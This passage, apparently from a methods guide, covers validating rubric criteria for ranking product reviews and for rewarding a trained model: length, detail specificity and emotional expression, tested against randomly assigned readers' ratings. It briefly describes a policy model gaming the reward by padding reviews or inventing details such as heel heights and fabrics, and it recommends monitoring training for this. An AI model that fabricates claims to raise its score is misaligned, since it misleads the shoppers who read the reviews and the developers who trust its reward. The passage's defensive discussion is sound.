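Someone also has to check the winning versions against the notes for invented claims, such as made-up washing results. A policy trained for a long time may find tricks that never appear among 16 versions, so the site still needs to monitor training.

Last, the site tests the finished rubric once on the 400 reserved reviews. If the rubric fails, the next version must be tested on new reviews.

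### Length, detail and emotion

*Review length* will probably pass every check for luck, because a program measures it perfectly and it may well predict votes in any sample. The decisive comparison uses ratings from randomly assigned readers. If length doesn't predict those ratings once the site accounts for detail and the other criteria, the site should drop it. Because length can stand in for detail that the judge missed, the site should also have several judges score detail and average the results. If length adds less and less to the prediction as the measure of detail improves, it is probably only a substitute. If readers rate padded copies no higher than the originals, the site also shouldn't use length in writing advice or a reward.

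*Detail specificity* is the stronger candidate to keep. If padding a review without adding facts raises its score, the judge needs a new prompt, and the criterion has to go through selection again on new labels. The site should drop the criterion if randomly assigned readers rate more specific reviews no higher than less specific ones of similar length. If the short trial shows that the model raises its score by inventing heel heights and fabrics, the criterion can still help sort customers' own reviews, but the site shouldn't use it as a reward.

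Mutual information has no sign, so the site must first find out whether *emotional expression* goes with more votes or fewer. It should plot votes against the emotion score on the proposal reviews and write down the pattern it expects. It should drop the criterion if that pattern does not appear in the selection data, or if the criterion's weight keeps changing sign from one random half to the next. It should also drop the criterion if the link disappears among reviews with the same star rating, which would suggest that very happy and very angry reviews attract votes for other reasons. If emotion raises votes but lowers the ratings given by randomly assigned readers, it may predict attention well, but a site that wants to show its most useful reviews first should leave it out.
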